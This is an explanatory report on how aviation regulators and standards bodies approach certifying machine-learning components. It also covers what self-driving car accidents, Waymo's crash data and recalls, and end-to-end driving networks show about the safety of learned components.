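Four documents guide the development of an aircraft's systems. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, ARP4754B covers systems, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how they fit together. Engineers first list what the aircraft must do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They classify each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no safety effect, and set a limit on its probability per flight hour. The class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no safety effect. The engineers then divide the functions among systems, and each system's requirements among items, which are individual pieces of software and hardware. DO-178C and DO-254 apply only to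 items.

Luettig and colleagues tried this process on their own small learned component, a network that identifies which device, such as an LED of a particular colour, is connected to a computer that several aircraft systems share. If the network detects nothing, the cabin lights stay off, which has no safety effect because the emergency lighting is bright enough. In the emergency lighting, the same failure is hazardous. The level assigned to the network therefore depends on which lights it controls.

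The safety assessment therefore handles a learned component much like any other. The difficulty comes at the item level, where engineers have to show that the item meets its requirements. Luettig and colleagues conclude that current standards do not directly apply there. In 2024, they said that no commercial aircraft contained AI components, even for entertainment.

### The Statement of Concerns

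SAE International, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first looked for gaps in the existing documents and published the results in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee's later meeting with the FAA, summarises three gaps. The braking team would recognise all three: data take the place of written requirements, nobody can directly understand a complex trained model, and engineers cannot trace the details of its design to a functional requirement.

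Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe two further problems that have received less attention. One is connecting a statistical component to conventional ones. Suppose a neural network reads taxiway signs from camera images and passes the text to a taxi-guidance program. If the network outputs "runway 04" with a probability of 83 per cent, somebody has to decide whether the program should act on it, and what it should do at 60 per cent.

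The other problem is that the network in the aircraft may differ from the one the developers tested. They train the network on powerful computers, but it has to run on a much smaller processor. Suppose the network reports a sign only if the sign scores at least 0.5. On the training computer, a faded sign scores 0.503. After engineers round the parameters to fit the smaller processor, the sign scores 0.498 and the network does not report it. This can happen even if every line of the program that runs the network is correct.

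### EASA writes guidance first

EASA decided to publish general guidance before approving products. It developed some of the ideas with Daedalean, a company that works on neural networks for aircraft. Their first joint project, in 2020, examined whether existing guidance could apply to neural networks, and their second refined the concept of learning assurance.

Learning assurance means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new data, and tolerate disturbances to its input. To organise this work, EASA adds a second V to the V-model, making a W. One V covers the system as before, and the other covers data, training and checks on the model. The combined sequence runs roughly as follows:

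1. Engineers derive the learned component's requirements from those of the system and define the conditions in which it must work.
2. They specify, collect and check the data, with separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Developers train the model and test it against its requirements.
4. Engineers convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's processor and show that this has not degraded its behaviour.
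5. They integrate it with the conventional parts and test the whole system.

The fourth step would catch the faded sign. Changing the processor later also requires analysing which evidence is still valid, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. For the second and third steps, developers must record which data and training run produced each version of the model. If the sign reader starts confusing two letters, investigators can then look for mislabelled examples in that version's training data.

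EASA also asks for explanations that let engineers and auditors debug the model and justify its behaviour, and for explanations that let pilots use its output properly. When engineers cannot fully explain a model, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk. This is a concession to the absorption view, because it relies on the rest of the system to compensate for what nobody can show about the network.

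The concession has limits. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and no ML in items at DAL A or B. It also doesn't allow a lower level merely because the learned part belongs to a larger system. If a sign reader's function is at DAL C, its makers can't assign the network to DAL D just because other equipment surrounds it. Engineers who hold the absorption view would normally want credit for that equipment.

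These assurance levels are separate from EASA's "AI levels", which describe the role of people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 they work together, and Level 3 is advanced automation. A system that only advises the pilot is Level 1 even if bad advice could be dangerous.

### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA's guidance is not yet binding. In the meantime, the agency handles individual applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions a possible approval early in 2026 for a system that detects other aircraft.

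The EU's AI Act applies directly to civil aviation only in limited ways and relies on aviation law to incorporate its requirements (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). EASA therefore opened a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, to apply the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to aviation. The task's terms of reference are in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and write this framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published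 its responses. The second proposal had not appeared by then either.

Work on the guidance has moved faster than work on the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (AI that works by explicit rules) and Level 3 systems, which operate with no person present. EASA's rules for systems that assist a pilot are still unfinished.

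### The FAA starts from an application

The FAA prefers to keep existing requirements where they work, so it began with individual products and left general guidance for later. It uses documents called issue papers to settle with an applicant how a novel design can meet the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude to the pilots.

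Collins used a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. The pilots decide whether to follow the network's suggestion, and the function is at DAL D, the level for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk function so that they could concentrate on what evidence to require.

Collins first submitted a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method for showing that this evidence satisfied the existing rules, and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Like EASA, the FAA did not relax its requirements for the network because it was only one part of the software.

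This is good evidence that a regulator can accept a neural network without new regulations. It is weaker evidence about networks that recognise things in camera images, because Collins had an older algorithm to compare the network with. Testers can presumably run that algorithm to find the right altitude for any combination of inputs, so they don't need to define a pedestrian or have people draw boxes on images. If the older algorithm took one second per answer, one computer could produce 3 million answers in 35 days. By the 3/p rule, that many random tests without a serious error would support a claim of at most one serious error in a million, as long as the tests resembled real flights.

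The agreement also covers a method of compliance, which is different from a record of safe flying. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who describe it, works for Collins.

### A new layer between system and item

If EASA and the FAA accepted different evidence, a manufacturer would have to certify the same network twice. The two regulators avoid this for ordinary software because both accept DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is writing a similar common standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

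The main new concept is the ML constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes it as an intermediate level between the system and the item. For the sign reader, the constituent might include the network, the program that crops the camera images and the program that turns the network's scores into text. An ML constituent can contain several items or be part of one item, as a small network inside a larger navigation program would be.

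The new layer covers work that DO-178C does not. Engineers set requirements for the constituent, manage the data, train the model and verify it. Then they hand the result to software and hardware engineers, who follow DO-178C and DO-254 as before. Checking each item separately cannot show that the model in the aircraft still behaves like the trained one, so engineers have to test this after integrating the items.

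System-level safety assessment stays largely the same, with some added guidance on interpreting it for machine learning. The committee says in its slides that the draft "does not disturb the existing eco-system of standards established at system level". Of the three degrees of change, this is an added process for the ML component.

The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and are then frozen. An applicant has to assess the hazards first, and cannot use the standard if the resulting DAL is A or B. The standard does not cover security or human factors. The committee has planned a second issue for techniques such as reinforcement learning.

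A safety engineer of Leveson's school would worry about the claim in the committee's slides that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A sign reader could be 99 per cent accurate and still be dangerous if most of its errors were on the signs that mark an active runway. The committee avoids the worst of this problem by keeping the hazard assessment and setting the component's requirements at system level, so whether the accuracy threshold is adequate depends on the quality of that analysis.

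The standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE had listed a target date of 31 December 2025, but by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and examples are due in June 2027.

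These delays matter to EASA, which wants the standard to support its rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect experience from a range of real projects.

### Judging the process or the finished model

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different concern, which is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. This is an industry account, not an FAA document. At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. The examples in the table are invented for a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

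| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | Recommendations within 1,000 feet of the correct altitude |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational design domain and outside it | What the network recommends for an aircraft above its permitted weight |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | The average error on new flights |
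| Level of confidence | How good the calculation is, in statistical terms | The margin of uncertainty around a recommendation |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | The change in recommended altitude when the wind rises by 1 knot |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples across the full range of weights, winds and temperatures |

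The FAA's complaint applies less to DO-178C, which the FAA accepts even though it is also largely about process. An assessor can infer more from a good process when the software is conventional, because reviewers can also read the code. With a neural network, a team can check every label, record every training run and still produce a model that confuses two signs. Someone has to measure the finished model's performance to find that error.

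Measurement alone isn't enough, though, because the assessor still has to judge the test data, partly from how the team collected them. Data completeness, the last of the FAA's characteristics, also depends on that judgement. For a cruise-level network with a few numerical inputs, engineers can check that the data cover each input's range, but experts still have to interpret camera images. So the FAA's list and the draft standard look complementary, and the dispute is mostly about which should matter more.

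### Two networks for the airport signs

While the new standard was in preparation, other engineers tested how far the existing ones could be applied to machine learning. Konstantin Dmitriev of the Technical University of Munich and his colleagues built a system that uses a deep neural network to detect and classify airport signs. Their case for DAL D builds on *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), which compares DO-178C's objectives with a workflow for developing ML components.

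This case is easiest to make at level D, where the applicant mainly has to show through testing that the software meets its high-level requirements. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D and 62 at level C. Many of the added objectives concern the detailed design, the source code and how much of the code the tests run, and a reviewer can learn little from a neural network in these areas.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Bostanov (2023) argue that the system can nevertheless reach level C by using two dissimilar networks. They call this an established technique, and aviation's system guidelines allow something similar to ASIL decomposition in cars. If a major failure would require two independent parts to go wrong, designers may develop each part to level D instead of developing a single part to level C. For example, the system could show a sign's text only when both networks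 agree on it and otherwise leave the pilot to read the sign. It would then mislead the pilot only if both networks made the same mistake.

EASA's rule casts doubt on this argument. It permits level C, but a manufacturer may not lower a network's level merely because the network belongs to a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues could reply that they rely on independence between the networks, which is a stronger reason for lowering the level. EASA could answer that it restricts learned components because experience with them is limited, and that this applies just as much to claims that two of them are independent.

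The answer should depend on how often the two networks are wrong together, because Geirhos and colleagues found that different designs tend to share mistakes. If a sign is half covered in snow, both networks may misread it in the same way, and using different designs will not help much if neither team collected pictures of snowy signs.

### A level A function on paper

Engineers at GE have examined what a safety argument above the ceiling would look like. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. They assign it to DAL A because losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic. The report was written for the FAA but does not represent its policy.

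Three cameras, on the nose and each wing, feed three subsystems, each with an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A flight management computer compares the results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The conventional parts would follow existing standards, while the learned parts would rely on the Overarching Properties, an alternative way of arguing for safety that the FAA and NASA are considering. There are three of these properties:

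- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the system.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find a piece of code that no requirement calls for and ask what it does, but nobody can divide a network into required and unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to list every way the learned component could contribute to danger, and to cover each with a requirement on that component or on the parts that use its output. The argument is only as complete as the list, and they acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world.

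One requirement shows how much this depends on the rest of the aircraft. The flight management computer must announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check would miss cases where all three agree on the same wrong position. Suppose each network makes a dangerous error on 1 landing in 1,000, and 1 per cent of those errors come from a cause that affects all three identically. Those shared errors alone would go undetected on 1 landing in 100,000. An announcement also helps only if someone can take over, and one of the report's two scenarios has no pilot to do so.

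The input filter has a similar problem. While an aircraft is taxiing, rejecting an unfamiliar image leads at worst to an unnecessary stop. Just after touchdown, the aircraft is moving fast, and it loses its steering information if the filters reject the images from all three cameras. Paul and colleagues class that as catastrophic too, so a stricter filter reduces the risk of one catastrophic failure but increases the risk of another.

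The example network comes from public research. Its developers trained it on 179,327 simulated images of one airport, taken from a camera on the right wing and shrunk to 128 pixels so that a verification tool could handle the network. It performed well by day, but its mean squared error was more than four times as large at night as in the afternoon. For a version trained only on afternoon images, the error was 21 times as large at night.

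Paul and colleagues present a structure for an argument but not the evidence to complete it. They leave open how to define an unusual image, how to test whether data are representative, how to detect a network's failures during use, and how to give a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. An assessor could hardly approve the system without answers to at least the last two questions. Even the simple multiplication in the braking example requires such a probability.

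### What the DAL C ceiling means

Industry and regulators have not agreed on what evidence would justify a learned component at DAL A or B, but the ceiling does not mean that such evidence is impossible. EASA presents its limit as a starting point that it will revisit as methods and experience improve, and the joint committee describes its own as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Neither chose level C by measuring networks and finding them safe enough for major failures but not for hazardous ones.

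The ceiling is still set at a reasonable level. The table gives the usual probability limits for failures on large aircraft and the amount of failure-free flying needed to demonstrate each limit at 95 per cent confidence, using the 3/p rule.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
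| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could accumulate the hours needed for level C in one year, but would need a century for level B. Regulators do not require conventional software to pass such a test at any level, but an applicant with a neural network has to rely more on measurement, which becomes impractical between levels C and B.

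Despite the ceiling, machine learning can still be used in some aircraft that perform critical functions. A network can suggest a cruising altitude while conventional equipment handles everything that would be catastrophic to get wrong. Designers who want a network to do more can try to surround it with guards that meet the higher level, although EASA's rule limits how much credit they can expect.

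The level C ceiling is also poor evidence about whether learned components can be used in road vehicles. A failure that could kill someone would normally put an aircraft function above level C, yet carmakers already sell cars that use learned components to brake for pedestrians. They can do this without solving the problems that keep aviation at level C, because the driver is still expected to brake if the system doesn't, and a car without the system would not brake on its own either.

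## What accidents and driving records show

Companies test and run self-driving cars without some or all of the protection an attentive driver provides, so the cars' accidents and crash rates are the best evidence from the road of how machine learning (ML) components behave inside a whole system. The harm in each accident may have come from the ML component, from how the rest of the system used its output, or from the organisation that ran the car.

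### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

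The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. It gave each detected object a label, then predicted the object's path from the label and the positions it had recorded. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded the positions it had recorded for that object.

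| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
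| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Developers normally train classifiers of this kind on data, so the unstable labels probably came from an ML component. But the car could have stopped anyway. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. A calculation from the NTSB's figures gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres within those limits. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system had the nearly correct label "bicycle". If the system had kept its recorded positions from the previous three seconds, they would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

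Discarding those positions was a design decision, and so was the way the system handled pedestrians. It did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing unless it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing that way, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. The company knew about the hazard and relied mainly on the operator to deal with it.

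The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause, called action suppression, because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, as in this crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Even without the pause, the car would not have reached full braking before impact, because the system limited how fast braking could build up and full braking took 1.4 seconds. Uber later removed the pause and raised that limit fourfold. With those settings, braking from the same moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph.

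The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority, so engineers could have kept Volvo's emergency braking on from the start.

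The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the video of its operators.

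Engineers who hold the absorption view can argue that existing methods address most of what went wrong in this accident. Engineers using a hazard analysis like STPA would ask what happens if the software misreads the road, and who brakes while the software waits. Keeping objects' earlier positions, re-enabling Volvo's automatic braking and supervising the operator would all have helped without changing how Uber trained the classifier. Engineers on the other side can fairly say that the team also needed a requirement for labels to stay stable over time, which an average accuracy score does not test. But Uber practised so little safety engineering that the crash shows the danger of leaving it out, and cannot show that conventional practice would have been enough.

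Uber reported that, in a simulation, its September 2018 software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version kept old positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere, but it also labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from better labels, better use of them, or both.

### San Francisco, 2023

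On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, analyses the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using an external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

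According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact in several ways, but its software could not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. When that vehicle hit her, the robotaxi lost track of her. It then ran over what it had presumed to be a pedestrian, but its software did not factor this in when it started its next manoeuvre. It also failed to detect her under the car, although her legs were partly in view of one of its cameras.

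The robotaxi moved to reach a "minimal risk condition", the safest state available to a self-driving car after something goes wrong. Moving out of traffic is often sensible, but here the safe action was to stay still. The safe action can therefore depend on information the car has lost.

In both accidents, the system detected a person and then failed to use that detection. Conventional software can record that the car may have hit someone and keep the brakes on until a human confirms that it can move. Koopman suggests waiting for remote confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is in development. The missed legs are better evidence for the process-change view. Few training images are likely to show a person from that angle, so a team that specified its data by scenario would have had to think of a person trapped under the car.

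Cruise's handling of the aftermath was a separate failure. Its remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise did not volunteer this information to regulators. The commissioned investigation found that the causes included poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In Leveson's terms, the company cut off the feedback that regulators needed to control the risk. Cruise stopped operating on the road in the following weeks.

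### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a much better record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

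| Type of crash with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. The smallest reduction in the table is for front-to-rear crashes, including those where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

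The 95 per cent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. For three crashes, the exact method Waymo uses for rare events gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average over the same distance. If 58 is the right figure for human drivers, the true reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent, so chance cannot explain Waymo's result.

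The choice of benchmark is more open to doubt. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate, because US officials estimate that 32 per cent of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because it lacks data on when people drive.

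The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it sets a lower standard than an alert driver in a new car would. A study of insurance claims partly addresses this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

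Most of this evidence comes from Waymo. Its researchers published the main comparisons in peer-reviewed journals, and the company worked with the insurer Swiss Re on the claims study. But the crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures but cannot show how often crashes happen. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

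The driving record provides little evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have had three or four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a reliable comparison. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to show a difference, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's estimates. It also combines deaths and serious injuries into one count.

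Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulation.

The record also covers a limited range of roads and weather. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

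### School buses, floods and closed lanes

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a stopped Waymo car as blocking the bus and drove the car forward to clear the road.

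This resembles the Mars Polar Lander accident because the problem came from an interaction between parts. The old rule had caused no such violations until Waymo changed the predictions. Engineers had to ask what else in the car depended on the new prediction method, as they would in any change-impact analysis, whether or not the method used machine learning.

Waymo found the problem in October, updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, it knew of 12 related police citations over about seven weeks. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so they received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, compared with about one airbag-triggering crash per 3.4 million miles. None of the school-bus violations appears in the crash comparison, because no collision occurred. A fleet can therefore have a good crash record despite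 a dangerous fault, if the fault arises in a situation that rarely leads to a crash.

Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). But violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so human driving is a poor standard here too.

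The recall had corrected the conflict between the two features. In January the error came from a human assistant, and the system ended an already safe stop because of that one wrong answer. A better network might not have needed the assistant's answer. A conventional hazard analysis would have considered that the assistant could be wrong, and might have required a second check before the car moved.

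In 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A software update can reach every car within days, much faster than a mechanical recall, but the maker still has to show that the update fixes all the causes.

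Other recalls in 2026 involved equally unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The car had the information it needed, so the fault was in its response. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another recall, which followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions but something then briefly hid the officer from view.

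Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, the planned update must enable the software to detect when the car is in such a zone, so detection was at least part of the problem. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on the repair. The company has narrowed the ODD until the component improves, which is a conventional safety measure. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

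### Waymo's safety case

We can't tell from the crash rates how much of Waymo's success comes from conventional practice and how much from new methods for ML. Its cars have mapped routes, several kinds of sensor, remote assistants and a restricted ODD, as well as learned components that may be better than other companies'. Comparing Waymo with Uber or Cruise would not separate these causes, because the companies differed in nearly everything. The record also combines many software releases. A change can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did, so the average over 271 million miles may not describe the version now on the road.

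Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough by assessing each new combination of software and hardware before release, not by using its crash record. Its safety case explains why that assessment is adequate. The top-level claim in the safety case is that the driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo breaks this claim down by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria, and reviews the claims and evidence against them. The tests cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and how the company operates the fleet. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash comparison. After release, crash data provide a check on whether the process predicted safety correctly.

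Much of this would be familiar to an engineer from an older industry. The process-change view could still be right about the work behind the driving-behaviour claims, such as how Waymo chooses its training data, tests rare scenarios and decides which evidence still holds after retraining. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know whether Waymo's argument would still hold if the learned components performed worse than expected. The record supports the absorption view if the guards and operating limits would still keep the risk acceptable. If the argument fails without detailed evidence about data and training, it depends on the new methods.

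## When one network does the whole task

A car can tolerate a weak learned component if its other parts compensate for it, but some developers are now removing those parts. The camera network in the braking example has a boundary, an assigned function and an output that other parts can check. A self-driving car built the same way has separate modules that find the objects around the car (perception), estimate where they will go (prediction) and choose the car's path (planning).

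In end-to-end driving, one network takes in sensor data and outputs the vehicle's path. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) says the advantage is that developers can optimise perception and planning together.

### How the boundaries disappear

When developers train modules separately, each module has its own correct answers, such as the boxes people drew for the detector. In end-to-end training, the only correct answer is usually the path a human driver took. An algorithm compares the network's path with the driver's, passes the error back from the last layers to the ones that process the image, and adjusts them all.

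A model with two parameters shows what this does to a requirement. Let x be the distance to a pedestrian in metres. The first layer calculates z = a·x, and the second calculates the car's speed in metres per second, v = b·z. Suppose the drivers in the training data go at 10 m/s when a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. Training on their speeds fixes only the product ab:

a = 1, b = 0.5 gives z = 20 and v = 10

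a = 2, b = 0.25 gives z = 40 and v = 10

Both cars drive identically, but only the first version would meet a requirement for a distance estimate accurate to half a metre, because the number z is a distance only if someone trains the network to make it one.

Developers can add a second output to a network that does the whole task. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) describes a network with one branch for driving commands and another that lists surrounding objects. Training the network to produce the list also reduces the data it needs. A tractor is much more likely to appear at the roadside than directly in front of the car, so a network that has to identify every vehicle trains on more examples of tractors. But because the two branches are separate, the list can include a pedestrian whom the driving commands ignore, so testing the list gives only weak evidence about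 whether the car will brake correctly.

Some developers use "end-to-end" to describe only the training method. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that developers can keep separate modules and still pass the error through all of them. Engineers can then test the modules' outputs, but correcting a planning error may also change the perception module.

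### What the braking team loses

Suppose the team replaces the camera network, the radar processing and the braking software with one network that outputs a path.

| With separate parts | With one network |
|---|---|
| The camera may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100 | No output to measure, unless developers add a list of objects |
| People label the pedestrians in each image | The recordings show what drivers did |
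| Testers run stored images through the detector | Testers need a simulator or a track |
| Camera and radar each get their own miss rate | The network has to meet the combined rate alone |
| Reviewers read the braking code | Reviewers can read only the code outside the network |
| Engineers list hazards and unsafe brake commands | No change |

The last row supports the absorption view. Most of an STPA analysis concerns the car and the command to brake, so the team can reuse it. Finding causes is harder, because nobody can read the network's process model to see whether it included the pedestrian.

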